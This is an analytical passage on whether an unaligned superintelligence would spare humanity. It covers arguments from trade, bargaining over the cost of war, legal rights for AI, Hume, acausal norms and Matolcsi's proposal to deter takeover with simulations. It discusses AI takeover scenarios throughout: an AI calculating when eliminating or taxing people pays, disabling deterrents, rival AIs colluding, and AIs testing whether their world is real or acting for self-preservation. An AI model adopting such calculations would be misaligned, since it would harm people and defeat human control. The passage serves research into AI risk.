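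In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) are more hopeful about trade in labour. They describe a lawyer who earns $1,000 an hour and could do her own tax return in half an hour. An accountant needs a full hour but charges only $300. Hiring the accountant saves the lawyer $200, because doing the return herself would cost her $500 in lost fees. By the same reasoning, an AI might hire people for work it could do better itself, because its time is more valuable on other tasks.

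Unlike the lawyer, an AI could run another copy of itself. If half an hour of a copy's time cost $2 in hardware and electricity, the AI would never pay the accountant more than $2 for the same work. She would still have a comparative advantage but might not earn enough to eat. Scarce computing power could keep human wages higher, but it would also give the AI more reason to want the land and electricity that people use.

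### Horses and a little sunlight

Some optimists argue that a superintelligence would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so large. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky disputed this in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024). Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so a superintelligence that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would give up that fraction of the light by leaving a hole for Earth. Yudkowsky compares this to asking the billionaire Bernard Arnault for $77 of his $170 billion. Arnault could easily afford it, but that doesn't mean he would send the money.

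People also couldn't count on earning the sunlight through trade. Yudkowsky compares this to getting $77 from Arnault by selling him a cookie. Even if the cookie were worth $77 to him, he wouldn't pay that much if he could buy one for less elsewhere. Similarly, a superintelligence would trade sunlight for people's work only if it couldn't use the sunlight to produce something better itself.

Yudkowsky says that comparative advantage assumes everyone's labour will continue to exist. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was not always worth the hay they ate. Similarly, he argues that Europeans who reached the Americas could gain from trading with the inhabitants, but the inhabitants' labour was not necessarily worth more to the Europeans than the land.

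*Why comparative advantage does not help horses* accepts these conclusions but explains them differently. Ricardo's example compares what England and Portugal can produce with and without trade, so it assumes that either country can refuse to trade and carry on alone, a choice horses never had. If a dictator of England conquered Portugal, he would still want each country to specialise in what it did relatively well, but the Portuguese could end up better or worse off depending on what he wanted.

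A conqueror may take people's labour as well as their land. This adds to Yudkowsky's argument, because it means that people might be useful enough for a superintelligence to spare them and still have no bargaining power to protect them from exploitation. Comparative advantage could determine what work they did, while the AI decided how much of their output they kept.

### Why people do not trade with ants

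*We don't trade with ants* (Grace, 2023) argues that people would trade with ants if they could talk to them. It responds to pessimists who sometimes dismiss the idea of a superintelligence trading with humans by saying that humans don't trade with ants. Ants could clean the insides of pipes, drive pests away from crops or carry glue into cracks that human hands can't reach. People couldn't get these services by stealing from the ants or killing them.

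Grace estimates that a colony of a million ants eats about 2 kilograms of food a day, or around $3 worth of sugar, and might work for $5 a day. If a colony of meat ants strips 1.5 kilograms from an animal carcass in three weeks, it moves about 70 grams a day, more than the crumbs she would expect on the floor of a small cafeteria. The colony could therefore clean the floor for $5 a day, whereas a human cleaner charges about $35 an hour.

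Instead of poisoning ants, people could also offer them something to stay out of kitchens, perhaps honey in the garden. The deal would need very little shared understanding. Grace concludes that the main obstacle to trading with ants is language, which would not prevent an AI from trading with people.

This is a good reply to the claim that a huge difference in power makes trade pointless, but a weaker reason to expect a superintelligence to trade with humans. Ants are useful because they can do things people can't, and Grace accepts that humans may eventually have no such abilities to offer an AI. Ants might even stay useful to a superintelligence for longer than people do. Grace still expects people to keep some specialised uses for a while, because an AI could become very powerful before it could do everything they can.

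Humans can't build machines that do everything an ant does at the same size and price, but a superintelligence might be able to build better workers than people. If a household offers honey to ants it would otherwise poison, the ants are trading under threat. They are better off accepting, but the household decides how much honey to give.

### Contracts and the cost of war

A different reason for hope is that fighting destroys things both sides want. Suppose people and an AI share resources worth 100. The AI has a 95 per cent chance of winning a war and taking everything, but it would lose 10 by fighting. War is therefore worth 85 to the AI. It would do better to accept any settlement that left it more than that, so people could keep up to 15.

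If the AI's chance of winning rises to 99.9 per cent and its losses from fighting fall to 0.1, war is worth 99.8 to it, and people can keep at most 0.2. A peaceful settlement is still possible, but on far worse terms for people. If they can offer only a promise not to resist, the best deal available to them might be a painless death.

Weaker people would also be less of a threat, so the AI would have less reason to attack them. Modern governments, for instance, rarely worry about hunter-gatherers, who have no power to obstruct them. But the AI might still want weaker people's resources, just as the farmer wanted the forest animals' land even though they were no threat.

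Salib and Goldstein propose making peace more valuable by giving AI systems legal rights. In their model, if humans and an AI both attack, each gets a payoff of 1,000. If only one attacks, it gets 5,000 and the other gets nothing. If neither attacks, each gets 3,000. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both attack. A peace treaty would not help, because nobody would be left to enforce it after a successful attack.

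Smaller contracts are easier to enforce. An AI might supply a cure for a cancer in return for computing power. Salib and Goldstein suppose that each exchange is worth 3 to each side. After 1,667 exchanges, both have earned more than the 5,000 that either could have gained by attacking. The AI would need the right to make contracts, own property and sue anyone who harmed it. Companies, which aren't human either, already have these rights. Salib and Goldstein argue that a right not to be shut down would work less well, because it benefits the AI only at humans' expense, whereas a contract benefits both.

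Salib and Goldstein leave discounting out of the calculation and say that including it would generally just require more exchanges. But more exchanges may not be enough. If δ is 0.999 from one exchange to the next, even an endless series is worth only 3/(1 − 0.999), or 3,000, so the two sides would have to trade more often. At an interest rate of 5 per cent a year, an endless series of about 84 exchanges a year would be worth more than 5,000.

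Peace also requires each side to have some trust that the other won't attack. Even with contracts, war remains possible, because if one side attacks, the other does better by attacking too. More valuable trade reduces the trust needed. If peaceful trade is worth 6,000 in total, each side does better to trade only if it thinks the other is more likely than not to do the same. If trade is worth 10,000, a one-in-six chance is enough.

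There is evidence that trade reduces conflict between people. Salib and Goldstein cite research showing that Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims traded in the past have less religious violence today. In an experiment, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian stocks became more likely to vote for peace. But in these cases, each side could hurt the other, and neither could easily replace the other's people with machines.

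Salib and Goldstein acknowledge that their proposal to give AI systems legal rights fails if humans have nothing to offer. An AI might buy people's resources, but once it had bought everything it wanted, trade would continue only if human labour was still valuable to it. Legal rights might therefore make peace more likely while AI systems still need people, but might not protect people from a system that no longer needs them.

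### Hume's weaker creatures

Hume discussed a version of this problem long before AI. In *Of Justice*, a section of the *Enquiry*, he imagines rational creatures living among humans but so weak in body and mind that they could never resist mistreatment or make anyone regret it. He thinks people should treat them gently out of humanity but would not owe them justice. The creatures could own nothing that people wanted to take, and their only protection would be people's "compassion and kindness."

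Hume holds that justice exists because it is useful to those who live under it, and that society requires "a degree of equality". *Hume on Resentment* points out that he describes the creatures' position in words that sound social, such as command and obedience, yet denies that they and their masters form a society.

If a superintelligence had the same power over humans that people have over Hume's creatures, it would have no selfish reason to treat humans justly. It might also lack the compassion that Hume expects people to feel for the creatures. Thompson's credit model suggests that there may be a selfish reason in one case. Hume says the creatures must immediately give up whatever their masters want, but they can't give up something they haven't made yet. If they could refuse to work, and their masters needed the work, they would have some power.

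Hume also warns against assuming too quickly that another group is this weak. He writes that Europeans' great superiority over Native Americans tempted them to think Native Americans were this weak, and to abandon justice and even humanity in dealing with them. He adds that men in many countries had reduced women to a similar slavery, but that women were commonly able to gain a share of society's rights. An AI could make the same mistake about humans, but the less able people really were to resist, the less the mistake would harm it.

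### What would decide the matter

For the AI to need people's output, they must be worth more to it than the best alternative use of the resources that keep them alive, but they don't have to be the best at anything. In the earlier example, eliminating them stops being worthwhile if the tax rises from 30 to more than 40 a period. Better tools might raise it that far by making people more productive, but the same technology would probably also increase what the AI could earn without them.

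The more an AI would lose in a conflict with humans, the more patient it must be for eliminating them to be worthwhile. If it would lose 1,000 instead of 100, the threshold for δ rises from 0.9 to 0.99, and if it would lose 10,000, the threshold rises to 0.999. Salib and Goldstein mention that people might deliberately increase the AI's losses with a system that would destroy resources it wanted if it took over. That would deter the AI only if it couldn't disable the system first. An AI could also tax people while attacking them would bring large losses, and wait to attack until the losses would be small.

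Competition between AI systems could help people in two ways. People might be able to move to whichever system took least from them, as in Thompson's second model. Or, if two systems were nearly equal in strength, people's support might decide which one prevailed, so each would value even a weak ally. But the rivals might instead agree to remove people and share the land. A system that spared people could also grow more slowly than a rival that used the same land more productively. A single dominant system could be more generous without being overtaken, but it would face no competitive pressure to do so.

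The AI's aims would matter most if it did not need people and had little to fear from them. Yudkowsky doubts that developers will build a superintelligence with modest ambitions. If an AI escaped into the woods with one small solar panel and bothered nobody, its developer would consider it a failure and build another. Even an AI that wanted an easy life might create a more ambitious system to work for it.

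At an interest rate of 5 per cent, a superintelligence that left Earth its sunlight forever and used the rest of the Sun's output would give up the equivalent of about three-tenths of a second's income. Even a slight concern for people could be enough for it to accept that loss. Yudkowsky agrees that the billionaire Bernard Arnault could easily spend $77 on something he wanted, but he doesn't think developers know how to make a superintelligence want people to survive. Without such a concern, a system that gained nothing from people would have no reason to give up even that much for them.

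## The chance of answering to someone stronger

A superintelligence that needs nothing from people might still have a selfish reason to spare them if it could one day be at the mercy of something stronger. This stronger power might be an alien civilisation it meets in space, or whoever runs the simulation it unknowingly lives in.

The argument has three premises. The agent must have some real chance of facing a stronger one. The stronger agent must treat the first as the first treated weaker agents. The first agent must also expect to lose less by showing restraint than by risking harsh treatment. The argument doesn't require the weak to retaliate, leave or warn anybody, so it is aimed at agents that have no other reason for restraint.

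Suppose that sparing the weak uses up 0.1 per cent of an agent's resources, and that a stronger judge would take half the resources of an agent that hadn't spared them. Sparing them is the better choice if the chance of facing such a judge exceeds 0.001/0.5, or 0.2 per cent, so restraint can make sense even for an agent that thinks the judge very unlikely. This resembles ordinary concern for reputation, except that the judge may not exist.

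### A ladder of civilisations

Suppose each civilisation in a series discovers a weaker one and is later discovered by a stronger one. A civilisation that plunders the weaker one gains 1, and its victim loses 2. If they all plunder, nearly every civilisation ends up 1 worse off than if they had all held back. But a civilisation gains nothing by being the only one to hold back, because the stronger one will plunder it anyway.

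Now suppose stronger civilisations follow a different rule, in which they spare those who spared others and plunder those who didn't. A civilisation gains 1 by plundering but loses 2 if it is later plundered itself, so it holds back if it thinks there is more than an even chance of meeting a stronger civilisation that follows the rule. Punishing plunderers is easy to explain because it is profitable, provided that even stronger civilisations don't count it as plunder. Sparing the merciful is harder to explain, because the stronger civilisation gives up a gain of 1, and its only selfish reason to do so is that it may meet an even stronger one later.

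Mercy and plunder each sustain themselves once everyone expects them. Mercy would leave nearly everyone better off, but an agent can't infer from this which rule stronger strangers follow. If the strongest civilisation knew that it was the strongest, it would plunder freely. The next strongest would then expect to lose everything whatever it did, so it would have no reason to show mercy either, and the same reasoning would apply to each weaker civilisation in turn. Cooperation fails in much the same way in a repeated prisoner's dilemma when the players know which round is the last.

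Some versions try to prevent this by ensuring that no agent can be certain it is at the top. *Message to Any Future AI* suggests that an AI may be in a simulation that has an unknown number of levels and is testing its benevolence. In *Karma tests in logical counterfactual simulations*, the judges give more resources to agents that are kind to weaker ones. The judges are only a little less generous to harsh agents, because they may be taking such a test themselves.

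That leniency weakens the deterrent. If the judge takes 1 per cent of a harsh agent's resources instead of half, the chance of being judged must be at least 10 per cent, rather than 0.2 per cent, to justify restraint.

### Norms among strangers who never meet

In the draft paper *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2024) argues that someone stronger probably exists. He uses "cosmic host" for whatever powers dominate at the largest scale, which might be galactic civilisations, simulators, superintelligences or gods. The universe may be infinite, our world may be a simulation, or humans may create one themselves, and any of these would be enough for such a power to exist.

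Bostrom thinks humans, and any superintelligence they build, would have prudential as well as moral reasons to respect the host's norms. The host might eventually reach them. Even if it never did, it could predict their behavior and, depending on the prediction, help or neglect something they cared about in a region it controlled.

This supports the premise that there is someone to answer to much better than the premise that they would want mercy for the weak. Bostrom doesn't claim to know the norms, and he mentions that more powerful civilisations may have more say in them. He also considers a host made up mostly of AI systems that escaped their creators' intentions and ended up sharing a goal. Such a host might prefer humanity's AI to turn out the same way. *What can we say about the cosmic host* objects that Bostrom's assumptions about the motives of aliens and advanced AI systems need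 better grounding, and questions whether the idea is mostly unfalsifiable.

Critch (2023), in *Acausal normalcy*, says more about what the norms might be. Acausal trade is an exchange between parties that can't communicate or affect each other. Each works out what the other would do and acts accordingly, so one civilisation might look after something another values because it expects the other to be doing the same for it. In many stories about acausal trade, the two civilisations simulate each other. Critch thinks reasoning about each other would be far more efficient, because A's simulation of B would have to include B's simulation of A, and so on without end, whereas a short proof can establish what the other would do.

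He expects this reasoning to lead to widely shared norms more than to individual bargains. One likely norm is that boundaries such as a person's skin, a fence or a national border should be crossed only with consent. Under this norm, aliens should get our consent in some fashion before visiting Earth. An AI that took everything from the people on Earth would clearly violate it.

A comment on *Acausal normalcy* suggests how a penalty could work without any contact between agents. In a related theory, evidential cooperation in large worlds, agents that try to exploit the arrangement automatically lose the others' cooperation. As with Hobbes's Foole, this hurts only an agent that wants what the others offer.

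The researcher Wei Dai raised a more basic problem in reply to Critch. If most civilisations lose control of the AI systems they build, most members of this "acausal economy" may be such systems. They might well respect each other's borders, but they needn't respect those of creatures as weak as the ones they replaced. Critch himself strongly suspects that the norms aren't compelling enough for AI systems to discover and obey them automatically. *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* also points out that agents with acausal decision theories aren't necessarily the ones that acquire the most resources.

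### Ten planets for sparing one

Matolcsi (2024), in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*, proposes that people become the judges. If humanity keeps control of its AI systems and spreads through space, it could run many simulations of societies about to build superintelligence, make them realistic enough to fool a young AI, and watch what happens whenever an AI takes over in one of them.

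To pass, the AI must stop anyone from building another dangerous AI but otherwise leave people unharmed. It must also change its own code so that it will let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years. It must do this before it is clever enough to find out whether its world is real. An AI that passes gets ten real planets, while one that fails can expect at best a server to run on.

An AI that took over the real Earth would then face a gamble. By sparing people, it would lose one planet if the world is real but gain ten if the world is one of these simulations. An AI that values all planets equally should spare people if the chance of being in such a simulation exceeds 1 in 11, or about 9 per cent. If the reward were 100 planets, a chance of about 1 per cent would be enough. An AI that cares mainly about its own survival should be easier to persuade, because it has little use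 for one more planet and much to lose by being switched off.

Sparing Earth might also slow the AI's expansion into space, letting some galaxies drift out of reach. Matolcsi estimates that a year's delay would lose the AI at most one part in 100 million of the resources it could otherwise reach. That is far more than ten planets, so he would raise the payment for an AI that cared about the delay.

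*The Simulation Gambit* extends the idea to several AI systems that might plot together. Each would have to fear the simulators and also that a fellow conspirator was part of the test.

Habryka, a commenter on Matolcsi's proposal, argued that the same reasoning applies to the people using it, since those who tricked young superintelligences could expect retaliation from mature ones. Matolcsi replied that he wasn't threatening anyone and that every AI in his simulations would be better off for having existed.

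### Whether the survivors could pay

Matolcsi was answering Nate Soares, an AI researcher who had argued against such hopes in *Decision theory does not imply that we get to have nice things*. Soares accepted that he might to some small degree be living in a simulation, but in the passage Matolcsi quotes, he saw "no particular reason" to expect the simulators to reward an AI for being nice to humans.

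This is an objection to the premise that the stronger agent will reward restraint. Matolcsi replies that humanity's descendants would have at least as much reason to simulate this period as anyone else, and that some of them would care about people in less fortunate worlds. He also hopes that an AI will read his proposal and take it as evidence that successful civilisations make such plans.

Wei Dai doubted that people today could bind their descendants to pay. He compared the promise to a child's vow to spend any future fortune on comic books and action figures. Matolcsi conceded that the commitment wouldn't be binding, but thought that a rich adult would usually honour a solemn childhood promise to spend one hundred-millionth of the money that way. Wei Dai wasn't convinced, because spending matters less to us as we get richer partly because we run out of good uses for money, and people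 with a whole universe to fill might not regard even that fraction as trivial.

Soares's main objection in the same discussion was about the size of the payment. Giving humanity a 50 per cent chance of building a safe superintelligence doesn't mean that half of the worlds like ours succeed, because the outcome may already be almost certain without our knowing which way it will go. If success required 75 more events to go the right way, each with a 50 per cent chance, only about one world in 38 billion trillion would succeed. Its inhabitants could spend their whole universe and barely buy back a single star for the others.

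Matolcsi answered that the resources could come from other civilisations much like ours that had done better from the start, not only from worlds that split off from ours at the last minute. Soares pointed out that including those civilisations also means including failed ones that need rescuing. Matolcsi thought that only the ratio of successes to failures mattered. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher, guessed that evolved life controls around half of all resources and that using a hundred-millionth of the total should be enough to save people from being killed. If he is even roughly right, successful civilisations could provide that much, but nobody has a way to check.

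Lucius Bushnaq objected that the AI could run simulations too. After it had won, it could simulate young AI systems that took everything and went unpunished, which would make its younger self more confident that nobody would punish it. If humans had only a tiny chance of winning, the AI would have far more resources for such simulations than they would. He concluded that people could expect a share roughly proportional to their chance of winning. Matolcsi replied that the AI would have to offer larger payments than the humans, as well as match their number of simulations. Some humans would give up many planets to save one Earth, but an AI that valued all planets equally wouldn't give up more than one to gain it.

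Yudkowsky objects that people have nothing a superintelligence couldn't get elsewhere with fewer resources. This objection has less force here because the people being spared don't have to give it anything. Someone else must have enough resources to compensate the superintelligence for sparing them, and be willing to do so.

### Judges who want something else

A stronger agent might punish mercy, or reward conduct that has nothing to do with it. Suppose the earlier agent, which gives up 0.1 per cent of its resources by showing restraint, sees a 1 per cent chance of a judge who would take half its resources for harshness. If it also sees a 0.9 per cent chance of a judge who would take half for restraint, perhaps because that judge wants AI systems to expand as fast as they can, restraint reduces its expected loss by only 0.05 per cent, so it does better to take everything. Restraint leaves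 the agent better off only if the first judge is more likely than the second by more than 0.2 percentage points.

Blaise Pascal's argument for believing in God has the same weakness, since some other god might punish the belief. Matolcsi acknowledges that his plan could fail because there are many kinds of possible simulators, but he doubts that many of them are as likely as a successful humanity. An agent has much less evidence about judges in general, whose history and motives are unknown.

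A judge might also care why an agent showed restraint. Bostrom warns that the host may examine how someone reached a decision as well as the decision itself, and adds that "game theory may be morally suspect." A judge could therefore reject an AI that spared people only as insurance, but accept one that spared them out of kindness.

### Knowing when nobody is watching

The deterrent depends on the agent's uncertainty, which a superintelligence should be good at reducing. Bostrom notes that some prudential reasons for obeying cosmic norms may lapse as a civilisation learns more about its situation. Matolcsi similarly expects that as his AI spread to other stars, it would find it harder to believe that anyone would bother to simulate so much. He therefore wants it to bind itself early, and under his plan an AI that starts testing whether its world is real fails at once. This offers little protection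 from a system that has already learned enough to be confident that its world is real.

Decent simulators would also leave clues about whether an AI is in a simulation. Matolcsi refuses to create any being that would never be glad to exist, so an AI whose life was constant misery could conclude that it wasn't in one of his simulations and had nothing to fear from him. He accepts this because he thinks creating such beings would be worse.

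An agent that suspects it is in a simulation doesn't always behave better, either. Unless it expects someone outside the simulation to care how it behaves, it may treat its world as a game, as the models in the vending-machine cartels perhaps did.

An AI might also refuse to give up a real planet for hypothetical judges. Matolcsi guesses that an AI with this attitude would be too limited to take over the world, but he admits that some people who are very shrewd in politics would never take a simulation argument seriously.

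### How much the weak would get

Even if all these objections fail, the argument gives a powerful agent reason to protect the weak only while doing so requires few resources. In the table, the judge still takes half of a harsh agent's resources, but the amount the weak receive varies.

| Share of its resources that the agent gives up | Chance of judgment needed |
|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 2% |
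| 10% | 20% |
| 50% | 100% |

An agent that gave the weak an equal share would break even only if it were certain to be judged by someone stronger. A harsher judge would lower the chance of judgment needed to break even, but even one who took everything would only halve it.

Matolcsi asks for only one planet out of everything an AI could reach, and says that losing the rest would still be a huge tragedy. His offer also would not prevent a violent takeover. He would reduce the AI's reward of ten planets in proportion to the number of people it killed, but an AI racing against rivals could gain or lose a universe, so the reduction would hardly affect its choice of weapons. An AI that killed most of humanity and left the survivors permanently free would still receive two planets.
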